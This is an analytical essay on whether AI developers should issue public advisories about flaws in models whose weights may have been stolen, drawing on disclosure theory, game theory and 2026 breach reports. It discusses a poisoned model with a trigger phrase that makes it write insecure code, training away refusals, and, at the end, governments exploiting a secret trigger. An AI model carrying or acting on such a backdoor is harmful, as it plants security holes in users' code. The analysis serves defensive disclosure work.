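# Public advisories about AI model flaws as a way to warn unknown holders of copied weights

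## What an advisory is and who an unknown holder might be

A public advisory is a notice, open to everyone, that names an affected product, describes a flaw in it, rates the flaw's severity and gives users instructions. Software vendors publish advisories routinely. An AI developer could publish them for a trained model, and the readers might include unknown holders, whom it has no other way to reach. An unknown holder is a person, firm or state that has a copy of the model's weights without the developer knowing who they are, or that the copy exists. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. An advisory that warns one holder may also show another reader how to exploit the flaw. Nobody seems to have proposed or tested public advisories for stolen weights, so the case for or against them has to rest on related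 evidence: disclosure theory, policies for AI flaws, the record of software advisories, experiments on models and a few partial precedents.

Suppose a developer has replaced one of its models, and months later an engineer finds a backdoor in the old one, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Someone had tampered with the training data so that the model writes code with a security hole whenever a request for code contains a certain odd phrase. The developer's own service is safe because it no longer runs the old model. But while the model was still in use, an intruder spent several days on a server that held its weights, and the developer can't tell from the logs whether the intruder copied them. If the weights were copied, the developer doesn't know whom to warn, so it can either say nothing or publish a warning that anyone can read.

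### Why the copy stays broken

A hosted model is easy to fix because every request passes through the developer's machines. The developer can swap in new weights, screen incoming text for the trigger, close an abusive account or switch the model off, all without customers having to do anything. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, describes a similar advantage for ordinary online services. According to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, their providers can often fix a flaw for most customers quickly, while fixes to installed software take longer because whoever runs it has to install them. Some internet-connected devices may even have to be physically replaced.

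Unlike installed software, copied weights don't receive fixes from the developer, so the copy stays as it was on the day it was made. A report on securing model weights by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, describes two things a thief needs to use them. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the structure the model had before training, which a thief might infer from the weights. RAND compared the cost of running a model with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are two years old, but the size of the gap matters more than the exact amounts. The thief avoids the cost of training and runs the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, which stay on the developer's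 servers.

RAND's report covers how to prevent the theft of model weights. RAND called planning for harm after a theft important but left it outside the report's scope. A public advisory would be part of that planning.

Open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, share part of this problem because nobody can update every copy. But the developer can post a notice on the download page, and most people who use that page have no reason to hide.

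### The public record on stolen weights

A news search through mid-November 2026 found no confirmed theft of weights from a frontier developer, meaning one whose models are among the most capable of their time. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a victim may not know about it or may prefer to keep quiet.

Leaks are better documented. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, whose weights had leaked irretrievably. It cited press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. Both models' capabilities are now outdated, but the leaks show that developers can permanently lose control of weights.

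The nearest confirmed case is a smaller intrusion at Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies. On October 6, 2026, the company found someone misusing its internal credentials. According to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), its first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On November 9 the company revised this, saying that for a limited set of accounts the intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the early-October intrusion, whereas Inc. Russia lists model weights among the data from a second one, on October 24, through an outside cloud provider. None of this coverage describes them as frontier weights, and it is unclear how useful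 an incomplete model is to a thief. Nearly five weeks passed between the discovery of the intrusion and the news that it had reached models, and during that time Fireworks was in roughly the same position as the developer in the invented case.

Some of the better-known AI security stories of 2026 were not about copied weights. American security agencies warned of six China-based firms that had run distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model has its own weights, so an advisory about the original may not apply to it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that in April a small group from a private online forum got into the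 unreleased model through a system for Anthropic's outside vendors. The group had access to a running model, which a developer can cut off. In July, an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, reached internal datasets and credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### Who might hold a copy

The obvious unknown holder is whoever took the weights. A state service that stole a model for its own use has engineers who can test an advisory's claims. It would want to know whether a reported backdoor works in the systems where the model now runs, and who else knows the trigger. It would care much less that the model's refusals are easy to bypass, since it probably meant to remove them. A criminal group that wants to sell the weights has a strong reason not to tell buyers about a backdoor advisory, because the advisory lowers the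 price they will pay.

An unknown holder may also be someone who bought the weights from whoever stole them. No market in stolen frontier weights has been documented, but there is a trade in stolen access to models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports a finding by Google's investigators that some groups specialise in breaking into companies' accounts with AI providers, then hand over to others who resell the access. Those buyers get the use of a model at the victim's expense, not the weights, so the parallel shows only that this kind of crime can support a division of labour.

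A buyer first needs to find out whether the notice is about the model it bought. The seller may have renamed the model, compressed it to run on cheaper hardware or trained it further. The usual way to identify a file is a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, but compression or further training would change the checksum. A behavioural test, which checks whether a given input produces a given output, would still work after more of these changes. For a backdoor, though, the most direct test is the trigger. So before the developer considers a remedy, it has to choose between letting holders recognise their copy and keeping the trigger secret.

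An unknown holder may also be a firm that does not know its model is stolen. Perhaps a contractor sold it the stolen model under a new name, as a "custom" one. Like any licensed customer, this firm would want to know whether it is affected, how badly, and what to do. It would also want to know that the model is stolen. It is probably the reader most willing to follow instructions, but the notice can easily fail to reach it because it names a product the firm does not believe it has. The backdoor can also hurt the firm's own customers, who have stolen nothing, and any of them could type the trigger after reading about it.

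### From report to public notice

The software industry has a routine for announcing flaws. The original edition of *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines vulnerabilities as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". "Flaw" is a broader term that also covers violations of other policies, such as safety policies, and doesn't require an attacker. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw first and the public later, usually after a fix or a deadline. The guide divides this process into six phases.

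1. Discovery. Someone finds the flaw.
2. Reporting. The finder tells the vendor through a secure channel, or asks a coordinator such as CERT to help if the vendor does not answer.
3. Validation and triage. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. Remediation. The vendor isolates the problem and fixes it, or reduces the harm from what it cannot fix.
5. Public awareness. The parties circulate a draft, obtain an identifier for the flaw and publish.
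6. Deployment. Users install the fix, while the vendor and the coordinator amplify the message and watch what happens after publication.

In the invented case the developer is finder, reporter and vendor at once, so the first three phases take place inside one company. It completed the fourth phase, for its own service, before anyone knew there was a problem, and it can still carry out the fifth. The routine fails at the sixth, because the developer has nothing to ship to a holder and cannot observe whether anyone has acted. It also cannot warn affected users privately before the public, as vendors sometimes do, because it does not know who they are.

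Householder and colleagues warn that telling the public about a problem without a specific course of action can give adversaries an advantage. That advantage shrinks as users update patched software, but with copied weights it lasts until the holder repairs the model without help or gives it up. Silence is also risky because an attacker may independently rediscover the flaw while the holder remains unaware of it.

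The CERT Coordination Center (CERT) has published a notice about a flaw that had no vendor to supply a fix. The notice warned that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step, are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make them misclassify. CERT recalls asking whom it could coordinate with, since nobody could say which products contained such a model. A publisher can therefore issue a notice to an audience it cannot list. But this notice described a weakness in a whole class of systems, and a notice about one backdoor in one model would be far more useful to an attacker.

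The parts of a typical software advisory fare differently when the reader has the weights and no vendor behind them.

| Part of the advisory | What it is worth to a holder with only the weights |
|---|---|
| Identifier, usually a number from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities) | Works. Anyone can search for it and follow later updates. |
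| Affected product and versions | Works for the thief, who knows what it took. Unreliable for a buyer or an unwitting firm with a renamed or altered copy. |
| Description of the flaw | Works, and works equally well for an attacker. |
| Severity and impact | Partly works. The vendor rates the flaw in the settings it knows, and the copy may run without filters, or with more power to act. |
| Patch or fixed version | Fails. A stolen copy gets no update, and sending one would mean handing over a newer model. |
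| Workaround | Depends on the flaw. The holder can filter inputs, check outputs or stop using the model without anyone's help. |
| Contact for support | Nearly useless. To ask a question is to admit possession. |

The bluntest workaround is to stop using the flawed product. Householder and colleagues recall that in 2004 CERT responded to a flaw in the leading web browser by telling people to switch to another one, and that the advice caused controversy. Following it required nothing from the browser's maker, and the same would be true of advice to stop using a model. For an unwitting firm with other models to choose from, this may be the most practical advice in the notice. A state that stole the model because it had no equal of its own would be less willing to give it up.

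### Four things an advisory could announce

How much of this matters depends on what the developer has found, and "flaw" covers rather different discoveries.

Malfunctions are the easy case for an advisory. If the old model drops rows when it summarises long tables, a holder who reads the notice can avoid using it on long tables or check the results, and the notice is of little use to an attacker. It may slightly improve a thief's work, which the developer might resent, but it also helps strangers who depend on that work.

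A weakness in safeguards is a way past whatever makes a model refuse harmful requests. The usefulness of a warning about one depends on the holder's purpose. An unwitting firm that offers the model to the public can add a filter. A thief has no use for the warning, since anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away without it. The developer's newer models may share the weakness, in which case a detailed advisory would also help people bypass the safeguards on the service the developer still runs.

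What holders can do about a backdoor depends on how much the developer publishes. If it announces only that a backdoor exists, holders learn not to trust the model with anything important, but they don't know what input to filter. If it publishes the trigger, holders can block it, but anyone else can try it on any copy they can send text to. Retraining might remove the behaviour even if the trigger stays secret, but that would have to be tested by experiment.

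A dangerous capability is something a model can do, such as advanced hacking, that could cause serious harm in the wrong hands. It need not be a malfunction, so there may be nothing to patch. A responsible firm could respond to an advisory by restricting who uses the model, but a hostile holder would just learn what the model can do. Of the four, this is the most likely to be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread is expected to do more harm than good. The likely victims can make the best use of a warning. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic restricted Mythos to 40 major technology firms so that they could start fixing vulnerabilities before attackers exploited them. A developer worried about a stolen copy could likewise warn likely targets without knowing who holds the weights.

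## Theory: when publishing a flaw reduces total harm

The case for publishing a flaw depends on whether the notice helps defenders more than attackers. Lawyers, economists and security researchers have worked on this question since the early 2000s, mostly for software. Nearly all their answers rely on somebody being able to repair the flaw, which is doubtful when the flaw is in a stolen copy.

### What the theories assume about repair

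In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004), a legal scholar, reconciled two contradictory slogans. Computer security experts often say "there is no security through obscurity", while a slogan from the Second World War was "loose lips sink ships". Swire asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and the answers give four cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
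|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The inputs are ranked only as high or low, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out, so the scheme can sort cases but can't settle a close one. An advisory that prints a backdoor's trigger belongs in the bottom row. It counts as information sharing if holders can act on it and is closer to the military case otherwise.

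In Swire's account, the open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to third parties. Outsiders who read about a flawed AI model might well design a good filter for it, but only the holder of a stolen copy can install the filter on that copy. Swire also concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many third-party users, when nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and when no chain of command can make them put defences in place. The last two conditions apply to unknown holders, so a developer might have to publish the flaw to warn them, even if publishing isn't safe.

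CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity* summarises Swire's point that secrecy does little against an attacker who can easily probe a system, and makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless. Someone with a model's weights can probe it in private for as long as they can pay for the computing, so a developer gains little by hiding a weakness that a holder would soon find by experiment. A backdoor is harder to find this way because the trigger could be almost any phrase. Swire made an exception for passwords, private keys and safe combinations, which their owners should keep secret, and a trigger is more like a password than a design.

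How likely attackers are to find a flaw without help is the centre of the analysis by Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*. Suppose a researcher is the first to find a vulnerability in a popular program. If she discloses it, attackers read the announcement and break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix, at a total cost of C_pub. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless someone else finds the vulnerability, which has probability p_r. In that case a small group of attackers exploits it in private, at a cost of C_priv, until the news gets out and the public phase follows anyway. Disclosure lowers the expected harm only if

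p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

For example, if private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, p_r has to exceed 0.8. Rescorla chose assumptions that favour disclosure, such as that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker.

To estimate p_r, Rescorla used a public index of software vulnerabilities as it stood in May 2003. If finding bugs leaves fewer to find, discoveries in a program should slow as it ages, and the rate of slowing indicates how likely any remaining bug is to be found. Rescorla found no reliable slowdown in four programs, including Windows NT 4.0. Discoveries did decline when 1,391 vulnerabilities were pooled, though Rescorla expected pooling to exaggerate the decline. The pooled curve implies that a given vulnerability has about a 22% chance of rediscovery within one year and 52% within three, but Rescorla could not rule out a rediscovery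 rate near zero.

Even if attackers find every flaw eventually, most people would rather suffer the harm later. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the expected future harm on Rescorla's curve counts for 89% as much as the same harm today. Discovery by an attacker would then have to cause about 12% more harm than disclosure for disclosure to be the better choice, and Rescorla doubted that it would.

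The estimate of p_r is less well supported than the inequality. In a mailing-list exchange about the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that different people often find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough. These figures don't give a rediscovery rate for flaws in AI models, which people search for in other ways.

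Rescorla assumed that the fix comes out with the disclosure, so the number of vulnerable machines starts to fall that day. Slow patching raises C_pub and weakens the case for disclosure, and the developer's fix never reaches stolen weights. Rescorla added that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without announcing it. An AI developer can do this on its own service, so a public notice must be justified by its effect on people who run the model elsewhere.

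Whoever planted a backdoor already knows its trigger. Rescorla's advice that finders should behave as if they were the first to know of a flaw, unless they have evidence to the contrary, therefore doesn't fit planted backdoors. Warning holders about a backdoor has an immediate benefit that warning them about an accidental flaw lacks.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar view of rediscovery using a game-theoretic model of software vendors, users and a hacker. This model, too, assumes that there is an update to install. Vendors disclose a vulnerability by releasing the update, and users decide whether its protection is worth the effort of installing it. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search with little effort for a zero-day, a vulnerability still unknown to the vendor.

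The timing of disclosure also depends on repair. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats disclosure policy as the choice of a protected period, the time a vendor gets to release a patch before the public learns of the flaw. The length of that period affects how quickly the vendor produces the patch and how good it is. Stolen weights cannot be patched by the developer, so a deadline cannot speed up a patch. The developer may still want a delay so that it can fix the same flaw in its current models and privately warn licensed customers. After that, further delay gives an unknown holder no better remedy, though the potential harm may shrink as the copy becomes outdated.

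### Why AI may be a worse case than software

AI researchers borrowed much of this debate from computer security. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, it used that field's term, calling the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against adopting the field's conclusions along with its terms. They argued that a publication helps attackers only if they lack the knowledge and could use it. For it to help defenders, an effective solution must also exist, and spreading it must not cost too much.

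Programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe compared software flaws with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete fix was to replace each building's lock system.

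Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be closer to the example of locks, because it often exploits human habits. In one case they discuss, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

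This conclusion applies to some advisories better than others. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing mainly about research that helps people misuse AI against others. A notice about a dangerous capability is close to that kind of research, but a notice about a backdoor describes a defect in the model itself. In an appendix on unintended harms, Shevlane and Dafoe observed that the main remedy for a defect is to fix the technology, which can be done before or after publication. A backdoor in a hosted model therefore resembles an ordinary software flaw, but for stolen copies the comparison with locks is better because each holder would have to repair the model alone.

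### A formula for unknown copies

None of these theories deals with a reader who may not exist. Their ingredients can still go into a rough estimate of what a public advisory would be worth:

Benefit = q × h × b × a × f × L

- q is the chance that an unknown holder has a copy.
- h is the chance that the holder hears of the notice.
- b is the chance that a holder who hears of it believes it.
- a is the chance that a holder who believes it tries to do something.
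- f is the chance that the attempt works, whether by retraining, filtering or giving up the model.
- L is the harm that a successful attempt averts.

Each step's chance of success is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the benefit shrinks quickly as steps are added. Five steps that each succeed 70% of the time leave only 17% of L.

On the other side,

Cost = e × (1 − r) × H

where e is the chance that someone exploits the flaw because of the notice, supposing that attackers would otherwise not have known of it. H is the harm if they do, and r is the chance that attackers would have learned of the flaw anyway. The product e × (1 − r) is the added chance of exploitation. If rediscovery is nearly certain, the notice tells attackers almost nothing new and costs little.

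Rediscovery can also affect the benefit of publishing. A malfunction hurts people whether or not an attacker knows of it, so L doesn't depend on r. An accidental vulnerability does harm only if someone exploits it, so a warning about one averts much less harm when r is low. Rescorla's pessimism comes from this last case, in which staying silent does little harm.

Benefits to legitimate users go into a separate sum. These users include licensed customers who run the old model themselves and people who downloaded openly published weights. If the developer can write to all its licensed customers privately, the sum includes only the benefits a public notice would add to those of the letter.

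### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. The developer in the earlier example has an old model that writes insecure code when a request contains a certain phrase. The developer puts the chance that someone holds a copy at q = 0.05. It expects a holder to hear the news (h = 0.9) but gives only an even chance that the holder believes it (b = 0.5), and it sets a at 0.6. The harm to avert is L = 1,000.

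A notice with full detail prints the trigger. Holders can then filter it, so f = 0.5, and the benefit is

0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 6.75.

Printing the trigger also adds 0.02 to the chance of an attack that does 500 units of harm. That costs 10, and publication loses.

A more cautious notice warns users that the model sometimes writes code with a particular kind of security hole and that they should check for it, but leaves out the phrase. Holders find this harder to act on, so f falls to 0.3 and the benefit to 4.05. But the added chance of an attack also falls, to 0.005, so the expected added harm is 2.5. This is less than the benefit, so the notice is worth publishing.

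The full notice breaks even when q is about 0.074, and the symptoms-only notice when q is about 0.031. Changing one input at a time gives break-even values for the other inputs too.

| Input | Full detail: assumed | Full detail: pays if | Symptoms only: assumed | Symptoms only: pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q, copy exists | 0.05 | above 0.074 | 0.05 | above 0.031 |
| h, holder hears | 0.9 | never | 0.9 | above 0.56 |
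| b, holder believes | 0.5 | above 0.74 | 0.5 | above 0.31 |
| a, holder acts | 0.6 | above 0.89 | 0.6 | above 0.37 |
| f, repair works | 0.5 | above 0.74 | 0.3 | above 0.19 |
| L, harm averted | 1,000 | above 1,481 | 1,000 | above 617 |
| Added chance of attack | 0.02 | below 0.0135 | 0.005 | below 0.0081 |
| H, harm of an attack | 500 | below 338 | 500 | below 810 |

More publicity can't make the full notice reduce total harm, because h is already close to its maximum. Belief and repair have more room for improvement. The most uncertain value is q, since a developer with incomplete logs might justify an estimate of 0.005 or 0.5. Both notices increase total harm at 0.005 but reduce it by a wide margin at 0.5, so a better investigation of the break-in may be more useful than better wording.

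That reasoning assumes publication does the same harm whether or not a copy exists, which is right if a customer still runs the old model or a newer model has the same backdoor. If the old model survives only as a possible stolen copy, an attacker who learns the trigger can use it only if that copy exists. The expected harm is then proportional to q, as the benefit already is, so q doesn't affect which is larger. Dividing the example's figures by 0.05 gives a benefit of 135 against a harm of 200 for full detail, and 81 against 50 for symptoms only. The developer could therefore choose the symptoms-only notice over full detail without knowing whether the theft happened.

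Rediscovery changes the result for the full notice. Suppose the added harm of 10 from publishing assumes no rediscovery, and the harm of 1,000 occurs regardless, perhaps because whoever planted the backdoor is already using it. Publishing full detail then reduces total harm once r exceeds about 0.33. If the harm of 1,000 occurs only when a new attacker finds the flaw, r has to exceed about 0.6. On Rescorla's pooled curve, rediscovery would take roughly a year and a half to reach 0.33 and nearly four years to reach 0.6. Those times come from old software and are only illustrations.

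### How much to publish

A developer that compares each notice only with silence can still make the wrong choice. If the harm a notice causes doesn't depend on q, the full notice is better than silence once q passes 0.074. But it causes four times as much harm as the cautious notice and its benefit is only about two-thirds larger, so it doesn't become the better of the two until q passes about 0.14. Between 0.031 and 0.14, the developer should publish the symptoms and withhold the trigger.

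Whether someone gains from the extra detail depends on their skill. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people capable enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For a trigger, that zone is very large, because finding the phrase may be very hard but typing it requires no skill. A paper on how to train away a model's refusals helps fewer people, because using it requires knowing how to train models, and the most skilled readers may already have a method. Ready-made tools let more people use the knowledge. Rescorla cites work by Browne and colleagues in which intrusions stayed relatively low while attackers had only a description of a flaw, and rose dramatically once tools to exploit it appeared.

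Shevlane and Dafoe suggest biasing a release toward defense by preparing protective tools and publishing those in preference to other material. They warn that attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge too. A backdoor filter has this problem, because its list of phrases to block contains the trigger.

The developer might be able to partly avoid this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of the phrase, a value that is easy to compute from the phrase but hard to reverse. A holder's filter would hash each run of words in a request and block the request if any hash matched. The method would fail if the backdoor also responded to variations on the phrase, and an attacker could recover a short or predictable phrase by hashing guesses. If the phrase is long and unusual, publishing its hash might keep f close to its value under full detail while adding much less to the chance of an attack.

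Withholding detail also lowers b, because a holder can't easily check a vague warning and may not believe it. In the example, the symptoms-only notice no longer reduces total harm if b falls below 0.31.

### Where the formula fails

The benefit side assumes that repairing the copy reduces harm. But a holder who stole the model to attack others will do more damage with a copy that works properly. Suppose a successful repair averts 1,000 units of harm if the holder is an innocent firm but adds 500 if the holder is hostile, and everything else stays the same. The symptoms-only notice then stops reducing total harm once the chance of a hostile holder passes about one in four. A notice about a dangerous capability is worse still, because a hostile holder acts on it by using the capability, so a higher a makes the outcome worse.

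There may also be several holders, particularly if a thief sells copies. Replacing q with the expected number of copies is a reasonable start, as long as the estimated harm from exploitation rises too, since each copy gives attackers another target. But using average values of h and f can give badly wrong results when holders differ. Suppose one holder is certain to hear of the notice and can repair the model, while another is certain to miss it and can't repair anything. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although the notice works for half of the holders. If instead the holder who hears can't repair the model and the one who could repair it never hears, the averages are the same but the notice achieves nothing. A developer that expects different kinds of holder should calculate the benefit for each kind and add up the results.

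L includes losses to third parties, but a holder deciding whether to act mostly considers its own losses. Suppose a firm would lose 20 units if its copy went wrong, its customers would lose 980, and repair would cost 50. Repair is worthwhile overall, but a firm that considers only its own losses won't do it. The chance of action, a, can therefore be close to zero when L is largest. A notice could still protect the customers if it told them how to recognise insecure code, whoever had supplied it. The chances of hearing, believing and acting would then need new estimates for the customers.

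## Theory: whether a holder would believe a warning and a developer would give one

In the worked example, the developer estimated a 50% chance that a holder would believe its notice. But a thief has good reason to question the motives of a company that offers it advice after being robbed. The developer may also prefer to say nothing and leave the thief with a faulty model.

### From notice to action

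A holder has to notice the warning, work out whether it applies to their copy, believe it, and decide whether the remedy is worth applying.

A state service that stole a model from its developer probably reads everything the developer publishes. A firm that bought the model under another name, without knowing it was stolen, is more likely to hear of the problem from a news story about resold models than from a vulnerability catalogue.

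A version number may not be enough for a holder to tell whether a warning applies to their copy. Developers save many snapshots, called checkpoints, while training a model, and a thief may have taken one that was never released. If the poisoned data entered halfway through training, the earlier checkpoints don't have the flaw. The advisory could include the stage at which the flaw appeared, but rivals would then learn a little about how the developer trains its models.

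How strongly a holder needs to believe the warning depends on what the remedy costs. Let p be the holder's estimate of the chance that the flaw is real, D the loss it would suffer from the flaw, and K the cost of a remedy that works. A holder who considers only its own losses acts when

p × D > K.

Suppose D is 100. If scanning the model's code for security holes costs 5, a holder who thinks the warning has a 6% chance of being true should scan it. If discarding the model costs 80, the holder should be more than 80% sure the warning is true before doing so. A developer that expects suspicion should therefore list the cheap precautions first, since even a holder who thinks the notice is probably a trick may take them.

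### Why a thief may ignore the developer

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both.

Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, while her employer doesn't. The employer can believe her if she would be unhappy in a job that didn't suit her, because she then has no reason to lie. But if she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

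A developer addressing a thief is usually in the same position as the Sally who wants the better-paid job. Suppose the thief gains 2 by keeping a sound model, loses 3 by keeping one with a backdoor and gets 0 by discarding it. Before any warning, the thief thinks there is a 10% chance of a backdoor, so keeping the model has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. The developer wants the thief to discard the model whether or not it has a backdoor, so if the thief believed warnings, the developer would issue one in either case. The thief therefore learns nothing from the warning and keeps the model.

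A developer might instead want the thief to keep trusting a backdoored model, so that the thief's projects fail. The developer's statements would still be no more useful to the thief. Wolitzky notes in *Lecture 4* (2024) that messages carry no useful information when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

The developer's interests conflict only partly with those of an unwitting firm. The developer may want the firm to take the flaw seriously, even a little too seriously, but not to panic and drop all its products. Crawford and Sobel's model covers this case. In a simple example, severity is equally likely beforehand to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the developer wants the firm to respond as if the flaw were 0.1 more severe than it is. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the response it wants and the firm's actual response.

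An exact severity score isn't credible here, because the developer would always add 0.1. But the developer can credibly say whether the flaw is "minor" (below 0.3) or "serious" (above 0.3). The firm responds to each word with the average for that band, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true severity is 0.3, the developer would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3, it prefers to say "minor", because the response to "serious" would be too strong. As the developer's bias grows, the "minor" band shrinks. At a bias of 0.25, the band disappears and the firm should ignore the developer altogether. A firm that distrusts the developer a little should therefore treat a severity score of 9.1 out of 10 as "serious" and give little weight to the exact number.

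### When customers are listening too

A public notice also reaches the developer's customers, which can make it more credible to a thief than a private message. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when this happens. Let v be the developer's payoff when customers act on the truth minus its payoff when they act on the opposite belief, and let w be the same difference for the thief. An honest public statement is credible if v + w is at least zero both when the backdoor exists and when it doesn't.

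| | Customers (v) | Thief (w) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor exists | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| No backdoor | 8 | −3 | 5 |

In these invented figures, w is negative when there is no backdoor because the developer would still like the thief to fear one. The thief would therefore ignore a private warning. A false public warning would drive away customers, and the developer would lose more from that than it gained by fooling the thief. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. It fails if the developer gains too much from fooling the thief. If the −3 were −12, the sum would be −4, so the developer would be tempted to raise a false alarm and even customers couldn't trust its notice.

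This discipline is weaker in the running example because the developer has already retired its old model. If no customer still runs the model, a false alarm about it would lose the developer few sales. But Farrell and Gibbons leave reputation out of their analysis, and a company caught inventing a backdoor would probably find it harder to sell its next model.

Later work supports the general point. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) extends Crawford and Sobel's model and finds that a sender can sometimes inform two audiences with a public message even when private messages to them would be useless. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, reports a laboratory experiment in which adding a second audience changed how a sender and a receiver communicated. The experiment didn't involve anything like a state service reading a notice from a company it had stolen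 from. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should, but an intelligence service probably behaves more as the theory predicts than most people do.

### What would make the warning credible

The most direct remedy is a test that the holder can run. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable information, in which a speaker can withhold facts but can't lie. A test brings the advisory closer to verifiable information. Suppose a model with the backdoor writes insecure code 95% of the time when given the trigger, and a sound model does so 5% of the time on the same request. A holder who thought the backdoor was 10% likely should raise that to about 68% after one insecure answer and about 98% after two, if the trials are independent. The holder can run the test on a machine with no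 internet connection, and can try the same request on an unrelated model in case the developer picked one that any model would get wrong.

A holder can easily check a warning about a malfunction. If the warning says that the model drops rows from long tables, for example, anyone can give the model a long table and count the missing rows. A convincing test for a backdoor normally requires the trigger, so a notice that describes only the symptoms gives the holder little to check.

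A developer could make its warning somewhat more credible by giving the trigger phrase to an outside laboratory, which would test the old model and publish the result without revealing the phrase. Wolitzky describes a model in which two informed senders both tell the truth because the receiver can respond to any disagreement with an action that both dislike. A thief cannot punish a laboratory this way, so the confirmation helps only if the laboratory would lose something by lying, such as its standing with other clients. A foreign state may also doubt that a laboratory in the developer's own country is independent.

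A holder can also check whether the developer withdraws the model, moves customers to another one or pays to re-examine code that the old model wrote. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2014) similarly compares relying on a message with auditing. It studies an organisation in which one person acts on private information and sends a message to another, who needs the same information for a later decision.

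A developer's actions make its warning convincing to the extent that they would be too expensive for a bluff. Suppose the developer would gain 100 if a thief gave up the model, but thinks there is only a 5% chance that a thief exists. A bluff is then worth at most 5, so if the developer spends 20 on re-examining its customers' code, the warning is probably sincere. The developer is therefore more credible when it doesn't know of a theft. Once it has confirmed one, a successful bluff is worth up to 100, and spending 20 is much weaker evidence of sincerity.

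### The case for saying nothing

Even a developer that could convince the thief might reasonably choose not to warn them. A hostile state that builds its own software with the stolen model may be filling that software with security holes. A criminal group may waste weeks on a malfunction that the developer could explain in a paragraph. The developer owes these holders nothing, and a public notice would help them fix these problems.

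A secret trigger may also be valuable to the developer's government. If officials could get the phrase into a request to the thief's copy, they could make it write code that they knew how to break into. Governments already keep some software flaws secret for such purposes. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, described the case for using them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). The developer could also use the trigger to test whether a suspicious online service runs a stolen copy. If it sent the phrase and got insecure code back, that would be strong evidence. Publishing the phrase would undermine both uses, because any holder could then filter it out.

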